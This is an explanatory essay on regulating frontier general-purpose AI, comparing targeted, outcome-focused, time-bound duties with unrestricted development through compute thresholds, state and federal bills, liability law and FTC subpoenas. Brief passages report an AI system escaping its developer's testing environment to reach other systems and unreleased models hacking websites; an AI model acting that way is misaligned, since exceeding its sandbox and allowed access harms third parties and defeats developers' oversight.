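# Targeted, Time-Bound Oversight of General-Purpose AI versus Unrestricted Development

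## General-purpose AI and the two positions on regulating it

General-purpose AI is artificial intelligence in which a single model can perform many distinct tasks, such as drafting a lease, debugging software, translating a poem and tutoring a child in algebra. A handful of companies build the most capable models, and since 2023 legislators, companies and researchers have disagreed about whether those companies should have legal duties that others don't. One side wants to regulate only a few developers, judge them by results, and let the rules expire unless lawmakers renew them. The other wants development to continue under the laws that already apply to everyone. Much of the current dispute is American because several states have passed laws on the most capable models and Congress has not.

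### Models, weights and compute

The European Union's AI Act defines a general-purpose model as one that is "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks" and that developers can build into many other products. Its opposite is task-specific AI, such as a tenant-screening tool. The tool learns from past applications with known outcomes, and its makers can test it on other such applications.

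*Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) traces the difference to the training method. A general-purpose language model is first trained only to fill gaps in text. The developer hides some words, has the model guess them, and adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the next guess slightly better. After enough repetitions over enough text, the model has an internal representation of language that is useful for tasks it wasn't trained to do. Other companies can then adapt the model to their own purposes (fine-tuning) without knowing how it was built.

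Those internal numbers, called weights, set how strongly each signal counts as it passes through the network. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model, even if the developer objects.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. People use the abbreviation FLOPs both for this total and for the number of operations a chip performs per second. US laws usually set the threshold for a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, at 10^26 operations. Ten thousand chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second, would take just under four months to reach that total.

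The compute threshold is a proxy for how dangerous a model is, which is harder to measure. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), an early case for regulating these models, defined them as highly capable models that could have capabilities sufficient to threaten public safety, such as the ability to help a non-expert make a biological weapon. Anderljung and colleagues chose the word "could" because many of the precautions they proposed have to be taken before anyone knows what a model can do. They also admitted that the definition was too imprecise for a statute. Compute is precise, but Wang and colleagues consider it a poor proxy for most of the harms that particular uses might cause.

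### Development, internal use and release

During development, a company trains and tests the model. Internal use begins when the company uses the model itself, for instance to write code or help build the next model. Release gives outsiders varying degrees of access. A company that offers a chatbot or a programming interface keeps the weights on its own servers, where it can monitor customers and cut them off, but a company that posts the weights online cannot recall them. In April 2026, Anthropic took a more cautious approach with its Mythos model, which could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. The company gave access only to a limited set of vetted organizations, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier rules from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington.

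A law that applies only once a model is released may come too late. On July 23, 2026, Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, explained her support for a frontier AI bill by pointing to an AI system that had escaped its developer's testing environment that same week and reached other systems (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). Such an accident can happen before a model has any customers. Anderljung and colleagues had already argued for intervention at every stage of a model's life. But a duty that applies during development burdens research before anyone can say whether the model will be dangerous or even useful.

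### The two theses

The first position holds that general-purpose AI is advancing fast enough to justify AI-specific legal duties before harm occurs, provided the duties are targeted, outcome-focused and time-bound. A targeted rule applies only to the developers, models or uses that seem to create the risk. An outcome-focused rule sets a required result and lets the company choose how to achieve it. A time-bound rule lapses on a set date unless someone renews it. In a statute, the provision that sets this expiry is called a sunset clause.

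The second position, unrestricted development, holds that nobody should owe an AI-specific legal duty before harm occurs. General law still applies. Fraud is still illegal when a model carries it out on someone's behalf, and a developer whose product injures people can still be taken to court.

Targeting, outcomes and expiry are separate claims, and people accept them one at a time. Representative Scott Franklin of Florida praised the FRONTIER Act, which Houchin was backing, because it covers only "the handful of companies" at the top of the field. That reason would apply equally to a permanent law. Wang and colleagues want rules aimed at uses and effects, so they favor targeting but reject the target used in most frontier bills. A one-year ban on very large training runs would be targeted and time-bound, but it would leave developers no choice of means.

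Expiry dates need care because they can apply to different things. The Great American AI Act, a draft federal bill, proposes a three-year preemption of state laws on AI development, during which federal law would displace them. The time limit applies to the preemption, not to developers' duties, and protects the states' power to legislate later. However, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) cites a safety group's complaint that the plan does too little about the "dangers of advanced AI."

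Because the claims are separate, an objection to one can leave the others unaffected. If compute thresholds become outdated, that counts against one way of targeting and may be a reason to want an expiry date. But the first position as a whole is harder to defend than any of its parts. Its supporters must defend all three qualifications as well as the underlying premise that some duty before harm is justified, while a defender of unrestricted development only has to refute the premise.

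Other critics agree that general-purpose AI needs oversight but think a targeted, time-bound version is too lenient. Americans for Responsible Innovation and a coalition that included Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute wrote to Senate leaders in September 2026. Their letter, ARI (2026), calls for binding government-set safety standards, mandatory independent audits, and a federal floor that lets states go further. Its proposals do not include an expiry date.

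### A scale of regulatory strength

Proposals for AI law differ in how much they compel. From weakest to strongest, the main options are these:

1. *No AI-specific law.* Developers answer only to general law. Unrestricted development sits here.
2. *Voluntary commitments.* Companies make promises without a legal duty to do so. Twenty of them signed the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments in 2024, which include a pledge to withhold models that pose unacceptable risks.
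3. *Transparency duties.* Developers must publish their safety policies and report serious incidents. California and New York chose this level.
4. *Audits.* Someone outside the company must check its work. Illinois requires this, and the FRONTIER Act would too.
5. *Licensing.* Developers need government permission before they release a model, or even before they train one. The burden moves to the company, which has to make its case first.
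6. *Prohibition.* Nobody may build or release the models in question.

The step from promises to duties matters most to people who doubt the companies' goodwill. CSIS gives the example of Mythos, which Anthropic held back, consistent with its Seoul pledge. A competitor might have released the same model, and in CSIS's view no authority could have compelled the decision to hold it back. But CSIS also reports that on June 12, 2026, the federal government issued an export-control directive that blocked non-US citizens from using Mythos and a second Anthropic model, Fable. Export control is a much older power than any AI statute. The government therefore has some power even at the bottom of the scale, though it may use that power abruptly and for purposes other than safety testing.

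The EU's regime covers more models and more kinds of harm than any of the American state laws, including large-scale manipulation and violations of fundamental rights, but its requirements for outside evaluation are weaker than Illinois's. The AI Act itself lets a developer evaluate its own model. The code of practice that spells out the Act's duties calls for outside evaluators, with exemptions for a model similar to one already considered safe and for a developer that cannot find qualified experts.

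A rule's duration is also separate from its strength. A strong rule, such as a license requirement, could last two years, while a weaker one, such as a duty to publish a policy document, could be permanent. Most current American proposals that their sponsors call targeted would require transparency or audits, but the first thesis doesn't limit oversight to those measures. People who agree on all three qualifications could still disagree about how much the rule should demand while it lasts.

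### The instruments and their common core

The table gives the position in December 2026.

| Instrument | Date | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose chapter | Enacted June 2024 | In force; Commission enforcement powers since August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Signed September 2025 | Enacted |
| New York RAISE Act | Signed December 2025 | Enacted |
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed July 6, 2026 | Enacted |
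| White House order on frontier AI | June 2026 | Issued; companies take part voluntarily |
| Great American AI Act | Released June 4, 2026 | Discussion draft |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Introduced July 23, 2026 | Bill, not enacted |

Illinois modeled its bill on the other two state laws, according to Dougherty's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. At the federal level, the FRONTIER Act grew out of the frontier provisions of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft that its sponsors released for comment. The FRONTIER Act went to two House committees on the day it was introduced, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). If Congress does not pass it before the session ends in early January 2027, it will expire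 and have to be reintroduced.

CSIS compared nine frameworks: six state bills (one of them vetoed), the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice, the Seoul commitments, and a proposal that Anthropic wrote for legislators. It found four measures in all of them:

- The developer writes a safety framework, a policy on how it assesses and reduces severe risks, and keeps it up to date.
- It publishes that framework, with redactions where needed to protect commercial secrets.
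- It assesses what dangerous things a given model might do.
- It takes steps to reduce the risks it finds.

The severe risks in the American bills are catastrophic ones, typically a material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure 50 or more people or cause $1 billion in damage. Eight of the nine frameworks also require security measures, such as protecting model weights from theft. CSIS was surprised that Anthropic's proposal was the exception.

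This agreement shows what can pass, but it is weaker evidence of what works because the frameworks did not arise independently. CSIS attributes the convergence to the same companies, academics and advocacy groups taking part in one negotiation after another, and two of the nine texts are an industry proposal and a set of industry pledges. The bills also lost their most contested provisions. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, and no later state bill in the comparison kept that requirement. New York's legislators dropped a ban on releasing high-risk models. New York and California both removed mandatory outside evaluation, which survived in Illinois. The remaining provisions, which CSIS calls a "minimum common denominator," largely leave developers to decide how much risk is acceptable.

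### From licensing to deregulation and partway back

In 2023, licensing was a mainstream idea. OpenAI openly advocated it, governments gathered in Britain for the first AI safety summit, and Anderljung and colleagues, who included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, discussed licenses as one way to enforce what they already called "targeted regulation." By 2025, political support for regulation had weakened. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 the previous autumn, the British and American safety institutes dropped "safety" from their names, Congress considered and then abandoned a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, and the White House made deregulation its policy. After Mythos appeared, Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, spoke in the spring of 2026 of a process in which models would reach the public "after they've been proven safe," which comes close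 to describing licensing. The order that followed in June asked companies only to volunteer early access.

Concern kept rising over the summer as more incidents came to light, but legislation moved more slowly. By mid-September, eleven AI bills had cleared committee and none had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). On November 19, a second bipartisan group in the House published its own outline for AI safety legislation (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Democrats are set to control both chambers from January. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) thinks that could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight, but does not expect it to end the patchwork of state laws.

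## Unrestricted development: what it means and the case for it

Under unrestricted development, developers have no AI-specific legal duties before harm occurs, but general law still applies. Injured people can sue a developer under tort law, prosecutors can charge it with crimes, consumer law forbids it to mislead customers, and competition law forbids it to rig a market.

Both halves of the definition matter in hard cases. Software that looks for tumors may need clearance as a medical device before anyone can sell it. This requirement applies before any harm occurs, but it covers medical devices generally, so unrestricted development leaves it in place. A duty to report dangerous AI incidents is harder to classify. It applies only after something has gone wrong, but it usually covers near misses that hurt nobody, so a strict defender of the position would have to reject it.

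### Lawlessness, self-regulation and preemption

Supporters of unrestricted development usually call their view permissionless innovation. Thierer (2016), in *Permissionless Innovation*, defines it as a default under which people may try new technologies and business models unless someone makes a compelling case that an invention will do serious harm. He contrasts it with the precautionary principle, under which developers must first prove that an invention is safe. He says his view is "not an absolutist position." The Technology Liberation Front's *Does permissionless innovation even mean anything* (2017) reports that advocates rarely ask to abolish any law or agency. Most of them mean something closer to "don't rush to regulate."

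Thierer also allows an exception, writing that precaution might make sense when a harm is highly probable, physical, immediate, irreversible and catastrophic. His examples are government limits on uranium and bazookas. An AI-assisted pandemic would clearly be physical, irreversible and catastrophic, but people disagree about how probable it is and how soon it could happen. Much of the dispute over frontier rules is therefore about who has the burden of proof and how strong the evidence must be.

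Under unrestricted development, companies may regulate themselves by adopting safety policies, but the law does not require them to. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock describe Thierer's version of this approach as enforcement of existing law plus government support for "soft law," meaning voluntary standards and guidance.

Preemption determines which level of government may regulate AI, but not how much. Congress could replace state AI laws with stricter federal ones, so preemption produces unrestricted development only if Congress replaces them with nothing. Thierer (2025), in *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on "AI at a Crossroads"*, doesn't quite ask for that. He urged Congress to preempt state rules on frontier models, but he wanted the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to oversee their safety and said Congress could give it more authority. He also left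 room for "light-touch" federal transparency requirements. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, comes closer to supporting unrestricted development. He proposes no new statute and expects courts to extend old doctrines case by case, though he allows for legal change that is "rare, modest, and general."

### The argument in five premises

The case for unrestricted development has five main premises:

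1. Regulators cannot foresee the harms of a new technology well enough to write good rules for it.
2. Delay costs lives and economic growth.
3. Rules entrench the companies that are already large.
4. Temporary rules become permanent.
5. Existing law can deal with the harms that do occur.

The first four concern the drawbacks of regulating. Even if they are all true, some regulation could still prevent enough harm to be worthwhile. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on the fifth.

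### Premise 1: regulators cannot foresee the harms

Dickinson, borrowing from the economist Friedrich Hayek, argues that good rules require knowledge of particular circumstances, which is scattered among millions of people and keeps changing, so no legislature can collect it. Even specialists forecast technology badly. Winter and Bullock point out that for over a decade forecasters expected the growth of solar power to level off or fall, while the industry kept growing by roughly 25% a year.

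Dickinson adds that people have historically marveled at an invention, then feared it, then legislated. In 1901, for example, Minnesota required elevator operators to hold licenses, but only in cities of more than 50,000 people. Bad rules also last because the procedures for revising them are so burdensome that agencies often don't try, a problem legal scholars call ossification.

But the difficulty of predicting AI's risks doesn't justify confidence that nothing will go wrong. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) recounts how a House of Lords committee concluded in 2018 that the real risks of AI were "far more mundane" than superintelligence, five years before Britain hosted an international summit on AI safety. Some rules also need little foresight. A legislator can require companies to report problems without knowing in advance what they will be.

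Supporters reply that governments can also learn by waiting. Thierer (2025), in *Comments of R Street Institute on a Learning Period Moratorium*, proposed a temporary freeze on certain new AI rules while experts worked out which problems deserved attention. However, if the freeze also blocked disclosure duties, officials would have to learn from whatever companies chose to tell them. Hayek's point is a strong objection to detailed instructions for building a model, but a much weaker one to a duty to share information, because lawmakers lack that information.

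Someone can also expect AI to be unusually hard to regulate well without supporting unrestricted development. Winter and Bullock expect this difficulty, yet Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, calls the Great American AI Act the best federal framework for frontier safety so far. Bullock still judges the draft net-negative as written because of its sweeping preemption.

### Premise 2: delay costs lives and growth

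Delaying a useful technology deprives people of its benefits in the meantime. Thierer argues that policy based on worst-case scenarios prevents the best outcomes. In Reason's *Beyond Permissionless Innovation*, he says that strict precaution would have banned planes, trains and cars, which were dangerous at first and became safer through trial and error. The investor Marc Andreessen made the point more starkly in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), writing that slowing AI down will lead to deaths and calling deaths that AI could have prevented "a form of murder."

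The Trump administration adopted a milder version as policy in July 2025. The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) called AI "far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage." It told agencies to find and repeal rules that unnecessarily hinder AI, and it promoted a "try-first" culture in industries that had been slow to adopt the technology. Officials also worried that delay would help China catch up.

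Thierer's 2025 comments cite the internet, which Congress regulated lightly in the 1990s, as evidence for the effect on growth. By 2022 the American digital economy produced $2.6 trillion of value added, about a tenth of GDP. But this figure doesn't show how much smaller the sector would have been under stricter rules.

Two studies come closer to measuring the effect. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's store from 2016 to 2019, before and after the EU's privacy regulation took effect. It attributed the exit of about a third of the apps to the regulation and found that new app releases fell by half. *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, 2023) examined firms in France, where many labor rules begin at 50 employees. The share of firms that innovated dropped sharply just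 below that threshold, where growing would have brought new obligations. The paper estimated, using a model fitted to the data, that the rules cut total innovation by more than 5%, mostly by reducing incremental improvements.

Both studies support the premise, but neither measures the effects of anything like a frontier AI law. The privacy regulation applied to almost anyone handling Europeans' personal data, and counting apps leaves out any privacy people gained. The French rules applied to ordinary mid-sized firms. Frontier laws cover a handful of very large developers, and the studies can't show how much those developers would slow down.

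The burden also depends on what a rule requires. A license can hold up a release for months, while publishing a safety policy mostly takes staff time, so delay is a good argument against licensing but a fairly weak one against transparency requirements. Some rules may even speed up adoption. The Action Plan lists "a lack of clear governance and risk mitigation standards" among the reasons that sectors such as healthcare have been slow to use AI. The White House proposed voluntary standards and regulatory sandboxes, where companies test products in cooperation with regulators, but its diagnosis still weakens the claim that having no rules is always faster.

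### Premise 3: rules entrench incumbents

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries tend to acquire regulation and have it run for their benefit, an outcome known as regulatory capture. Dickinson explains that a rule may matter enormously to a few companies but only slightly to each member of the public, so the companies organize and the public doesn't. Agencies that lack expertise then turn to the regulated industry for advice.

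Compliance costs add to the problem because a small firm has fewer sales to spread them over. Dickinson's example is a 2024 Mississippi law that requires social media platforms to verify users' ages. The small network Bluesky stopped operating in the state, and Mastodon said that it didn't have the means to comply. Vice President Vance made the same complaint about AI at the Paris summit in February 2025, warning that restricting its development would "unfairly benefit incumbents." Lawfare argues that the public loses too, because dominant firms have less reason to pursue inventions that would disturb their own business.

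The obvious answer is to target large developers. Mississippi's law applied to small platforms, but most American frontier bills exempt developers below a high threshold of compute or revenue. A company that can afford to train a model with 10^26 operations can also afford the legal costs of compliance. Critics can reply that legislators may lower the threshold later, and that the largest developers still help write the rules. The second worry is reasonable because, as CSIS notes, feedback from AI companies has helped shape state bills.

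But companies also lobby against rules, so corporate influence is no more a reason to distrust a rule than an exemption. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) expected big technology companies to keep lobbying for freedom from state regulation. When House Republicans tried to block state AI laws in November 2025, a civil rights advocate said the industry was spending even more on lobbying (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*).

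### Premise 4: temporary rules become permanent

Lawfare objects to lawmakers' habit of calling new policies experiments. It argues that a real experiment needs a testable hypothesis, data and an analysis of the results, and that laws introduced as experiments may turn out to be permanent. A sunset clause is meant to prevent this by making expiry the default, though how often it succeeds is an empirical question.

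Temporary laws may well tend to persist, but a temporary ban on regulation could persist for the same reasons as temporary regulation, so this tendency doesn't favor either one. Thierer wanted his own freeze on AI rules to be temporary, and he offered two precedents, both of which have lasted a long time. The Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998 stopped states from imposing certain taxes on internet access and online commerce, and Congress made it permanent in 2016. A 2004 law that limited federal regulation of commercial human spaceflight is still in force and expires in 2028.

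### Premise 5: existing law suffices

Dickinson's best example is defamation. ChatGPT falsely stated that Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, had gone to prison for bribery. No human wrote that sentence, but American defamation law has never required a human author. Liability depends on who published the false statement and whether they were at fault. A developer could be liable for designing the model badly, or for continuing to publish the falsehood after learning of it.

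Physical accidents are harder. Suppose a driverless car swerves to avoid an obstacle that isn't there and hits another vehicle. The cause could be a coding choice, poor training data or an unforeseeable interaction between systems, and the victim may be unable to prove that anyone was negligent. Dickinson admits the difficulty and offers several ways to deal with it:

- Courts could change nothing and leave some losses to insurance.
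- They could impose strict liability, which requires no proof of fault.
- They could presume negligence when an accident is of a kind that normally results from it. In litigation over Toyotas that accelerated on their own, a court let the case proceed although the plaintiff's expert couldn't identify a specific software bug.
- They could judge an AI system's performance against that of humans and other algorithms, as the law professor Mihailis Diamantis has proposed.

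These answers work well for car crashes and false statements, where the victim is identifiable and the company can pay, but catastrophic risk is different. Liability deters a company only if it expects to pay for the damage, and no company can pay more than it has. If a model helped a criminal to cause a pandemic, victims would also have to trace the harm back to the company through the criminal's own choices. Dickinson replies that private insurance can protect people from losses nobody is liable for. That works for ordinary accidents but is hard to extend to mass deaths.

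Britain has tried an approach close to this premise. From 2018 its governments preferred to have existing regulators oversee the uses of AI, without regulating the technology itself. By 2021 the government acknowledged that this could produce inconsistent rules and overlapping mandates. After ChatGPT appeared, concern grew that nobody was regulating the development of the most powerful models. Ritchie and colleagues now recommend a flexible regulator for these models. Their recommendation rests on expert judgment rather than a measured failure, and Anderljung had already argued for frontier regulation in 2023. But Ritchie and colleagues do identify a specific problem, which is that a regulator that sees only the final use of a model has little say over how the developer trained it.

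### A test: the FTC's subpoenas

Events in the United States tested the fifth premise in the autumn of 2026. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection law, had opened an investigation of Anthropic and OpenAI that summer, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Walker (2026) reported in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* that the investigation became public on September 30, amid scrutiny of security incidents the companies had not previously disclosed. In some incidents, unreleased models had hacked websites.

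On October 14 the agency sent each company a civil subpoena of more than 50 pages. It asked for documents on security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing, according to *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026). On October 26 it also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026).

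The FTC didn't need an AI statute to do any of this, because its general authority covers deceptive and unfair practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them. It is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that benefits don't outweigh. If a company advertised safeguards it didn't have, the agency could act before anyone was hurt. State consumer laws have a similar reach. On the day of the FTC's subpoenas, a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI for allegedly misleading users, including children, about its chatbot's safety.

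An unreleased model might break into a stranger's website during a test. The developer would not have sold the model to anyone and might not have advertised it, and the website's owner might never have been the developer's customer. The FTC could try to argue that the developer's practices were unfair to people whose data the site held, but this is a much less familiar case than a false advertisement. Criminal hacking law generally requires intent, which is difficult to establish if nobody told the model to break in. The website's owner could sue for negligence after discovering the intrusion and tracing it to the developer.

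Consumer law also creates no general duty to test a model for dangerous capabilities and gives the FTC no power to approve the model's release. It works best against companies that have made promises. A developer that publishes a detailed safety framework gives the FTC more statements to check than a more secretive competitor does, so a disclosure law like California's would make general law more useful.

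Enforcement also depends on who is in charge. In 2025 the Action Plan ordered a review of FTC investigations begun under President Biden to make sure they didn't rely on legal theories that "unduly burden AI innovation." Fifteen months later the same administration used the agency to show that it would be tough. This change should concern companies that prefer general law because it is stable. Anthropic has said that the probe could be costly and could change how it designs its models.

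The administration did not rely on general law alone. In October, the president's new Super Intelligence Force, which FTC Chair Andrew Ferguson co-chairs, announced an industry-wide, AI-specific mandate to give immediate notice of incidents and fix them. The FTC's investigation has not yet produced a finding of wrongdoing, so it can't settle whether consumer law provides an adequate remedy. It has established that general law can force companies to hand over evidence within months of an incident. This power is valuable, but it is much less than the fifth premise requires for catastrophic risk.

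### Federal attempts to clear away state rules

Federal inaction can't produce unrestricted development while states keep legislating. In 2025 Senator Ted Cruz of Texas led an effort to add a ten-year ban on state and local AI regulation to the president's budget bill. The ban would have displaced state and local rules without putting federal ones in their place. State attorneys general, privacy groups and more than 260 state legislators objected, and the Senate removed the provision by 99 votes to 1. The Action Plan, which followed that July, took a softer approach and advised agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding funds. In November, Quinlan reported, House Majority Leader Steve Scalise sought support for adding a new ban to the annual defense bill.

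On December 11, 2025, President Trump turned to an executive order, directing the attorney general to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and making states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband program. The White House said it would not target state laws against fraud or laws protecting consumers and children. But an executive order cannot repeal a state law, and state legislators introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025.

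Accounts of the order's enforcement differ. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), an Associated Press story from June, found no sign that the White House had gone to court under the order or withheld money. But Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes suits by the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI over Colorado's AI law. In May, before any court had ruled, Colorado replaced that law with a weaker one based on notices. Pressure may have worked where legal authority was uncertain, although Colorado's governor had criticized the original law since signing it.

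On March 20, 2026, the White House sent Congress legislative recommendations calling for a "minimally burdensome national standard" that would preempt state laws, along with protections for children, intellectual property and free speech. Truth on the Market's *Guardrails, Not Roadblocks* (2026) praised the recommendations for relying on existing legal doctrines and focusing on actual harms, but said they gave little detail. In July the FTC proposed a policy statement under which federal law would implicitly preempt conflicting state laws such as Colorado's. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the agency has no power to preempt state law.

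By the end of November 2026, none of these efforts had produced a statute. The FRONTIER Act, now the leading bill, would bar certain new state obligations on developers but impose federal ones in their place. One of its sponsors, Representative Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, has since proposed letting stricter state laws stand.

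## Targeted: which developers, models and uses a rule covers

A targeted rule needs a trigger, a criterion that determines whom or what the rule covers. Lawmakers have four main options: the compute used to train a model, the capabilities the model shows in tests, the size of the company that built it, and how it is used. Most real triggers are both under-inclusive, meaning they leave out something dangerous, and over-inclusive, meaning they cover something harmless.

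What brings a company under a rule can differ in kind from what the rule regulates. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper, notes that a law could cover any company that has trained one model using more than 10^26 operations, and then regulate that company's security and governance as a whole.

### Training compute

The 10^26 threshold comes from an executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* (Bullock et al., 2024) puts the most capable models of the time at 5 × 10^25 operations or fewer, so the threshold would cover only the next generation of models.

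California's SB 53 uses the same number, and New York and Illinois have followed. New York's RAISE Act originally added a $100 million floor on training costs and also covered models made by distillation, in which a smaller model learns to imitate a larger one. Amendments in March 2026 replaced both provisions with California's wording, according to Maldonado's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*. The EU's threshold is ten times lower, at 10^25, but it creates only a presumption that a model poses "systemic risk," which a developer can rebut by showing that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones.

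A developer can estimate compute before training begins, which makes it the easiest trigger to use for duties that apply during development. But compute is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. Ball and Ramakrishnan found nothing in the machine learning literature to suggest that models become especially dangerous at 10^26 operations. They also point to o1-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024 that beat many frontier models at coding and math but almost certainly fell below that threshold. It belonged to a new type of model that works through a problem at length before answering, so much of the computation happens during use, which a training threshold doesn't count.

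The operations used to train a model are getting harder to count, because developers now use models to generate training data for other models, and training runs often fail and restart from an earlier point. A statute has to specify whether the extra operations count. If states set different rules, the same model could be a frontier model in one state and not in another, and a company near the threshold would have a reason to prefer the counting method that keeps it below.

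### Measured capability

A capability trigger removes one of the two proxies. The version of California's SB 1047 that the state senate passed in May 2024 covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, plus any model likely to perform as well as a 2024 model trained with that much compute. The final version replaced the performance test with a requirement that training cost more than $100 million. Bullock and colleagues observe that the earlier version guarded against missing capable models trained with less compute, while the final version guarded against covering models that had become cheap to train.

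Maldonado wants Congress to have CAISI, the federal AI standards center, write a capability-based definition and update it regularly. The EU's rules are already partly capability-based, since the Commission can designate a model below the compute threshold after considering its capabilities and number of users.

The main difficulty with a capability trigger is that it can't govern the decision to train a model, because nobody can test a model before it exists. The tests are also unreliable. Wang and colleagues note that benchmark tasks are often little like what people do with a model, and that fine-tuning or a different prompt can change the results.

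Ball and Ramakrishnan raise a more troubling problem. If discovering a dangerous capability brings new legal duties, a company can avoid them by not testing for it. The public relies heavily on companies' own testing, so a law that discouraged it could leave everyone less informed. Outside testers would help, but they would need a right of access, and lawmakers would need some basis other than discovered capabilities for deciding which companies had to grant it.

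### Company size and spending

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose that the law cover large developers. Their sample threshold covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year or plans to spend that much in the current one. They estimated in 2025 that only five to ten American firms were building frontier systems.

Ball and Ramakrishnan base their approach on financial regulation. It makes sense to approve drugs one at a time, since what a maker does after a drug leaves the factory doesn't usually make it riskier. Regulators supervise the bank itself because a failure in its procedures can turn a safe financial product into a dangerous one overnight. Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI developers are more like banks, because the safety of a widely used model depends on continuous monitoring. Regulating the company also covers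 risks that don't belong to any particular model, such as the theft of a valuable algorithm or sabotage by an employee, and avoids arguments about when an updated model counts as a new one.

A company could try to avoid a spending threshold by splitting its spending among subsidiaries. Banking and labor law already have ways to treat related companies as one, and evasion would be easy to notice in such a small industry. A harder objection is that dangerous capabilities may spread to cheap models made by small firms. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that they have no very good answer for those models, though they expect the largest developers to need special oversight anyway.

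The dollar amount matters as much as the method. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* describes a Michigan bill that also uses spending instead of compute, and covers anyone who spent $100 million in a year and $5 million on a single model. The annual threshold is a tenth of the Carnegie figure, so the bill could cover many companies that are far from the frontier.

### Use

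Wang and colleagues want rules aimed at uses and effects. They point out that writing children's stories, drafting contracts and screening tenants share little except the model's technical properties. A rule for the model therefore has to leave out most of what makes each use risky.

They also warn that technical triggers encourage evasion. EU law on genetically modified crops singled out one technique, recombinant DNA. Seed producers turned to chemicals and radiation, which cause random mutations and may be at least as risky. A compute threshold could similarly encourage developers to seek other ways to build equally dangerous models.

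But use-based rules can cover a very wide range of activities. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite HB 1709, a 2025 Texas bill that would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI that affected access to jobs, loans and other services. They argue that a business advertising a vacancy on social media might have needed an assessment, because the platform's algorithm influences who sees the advertisement. Better drafting could exclude that case, but it couldn't fix the problem that some dangerous properties arise in training, when no user is present, and remain hidden from users afterward. In *AI Is Not A Product*, Leicht adds that product rules don't cover a model its developer uses only internally.

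The two camps disagree less than they appear to. Wang and colleagues accept technical triggers as a last resort if rules based on use are impractical, the risk is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology, and the benefits outweigh the harms. Rules based on use are practical for tenant screening but arguably not for AI-assisted biological attacks, since they won't deter someone planning mass murder. Maldonado would divide regulation in much the same way, with frontier laws for catastrophic risk and separate laws for discrimination and surveillance.

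### Three companies under the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act combines compute with company size. Any company that has trained a model above 10^26 operations, or started to, is a "frontier developer." Two higher tiers depend on revenue and AI spending over the previous 36 months, including those of affiliated companies:

- A "large" developer has more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending.
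- A "very large" developer has more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending.

A company has to meet both tests to enter a tier. Suppose that three companies have each trained a model above the compute line:

| Company | Revenue, 36 months | AI spending, 36 months | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $300 million | $2 billion | Large |
| B | $20 billion | $40 billion | Very large |
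| C | None | $12 billion | Frontier developer only |

Company A must publish a safety framework and hire an outside auditor every year to check that it follows the framework. Company B must do the same and also retain an independent verification organization (IVO), a licensed private body that judges whether the company's safety measures are adequate.

Company C has spent six times as much as A, but it falls outside both upper tiers because it has no revenue. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, developers in the bottom tier must report critical safety incidents and publish a transparency report when they deploy a new model. If C never deployed its model, it would only have to report incidents. The Secretary of Commerce could still suspend C's work in an emergency, but no auditor or IVO would be examining the company, so the Secretary would depend heavily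 on C to reveal the danger.

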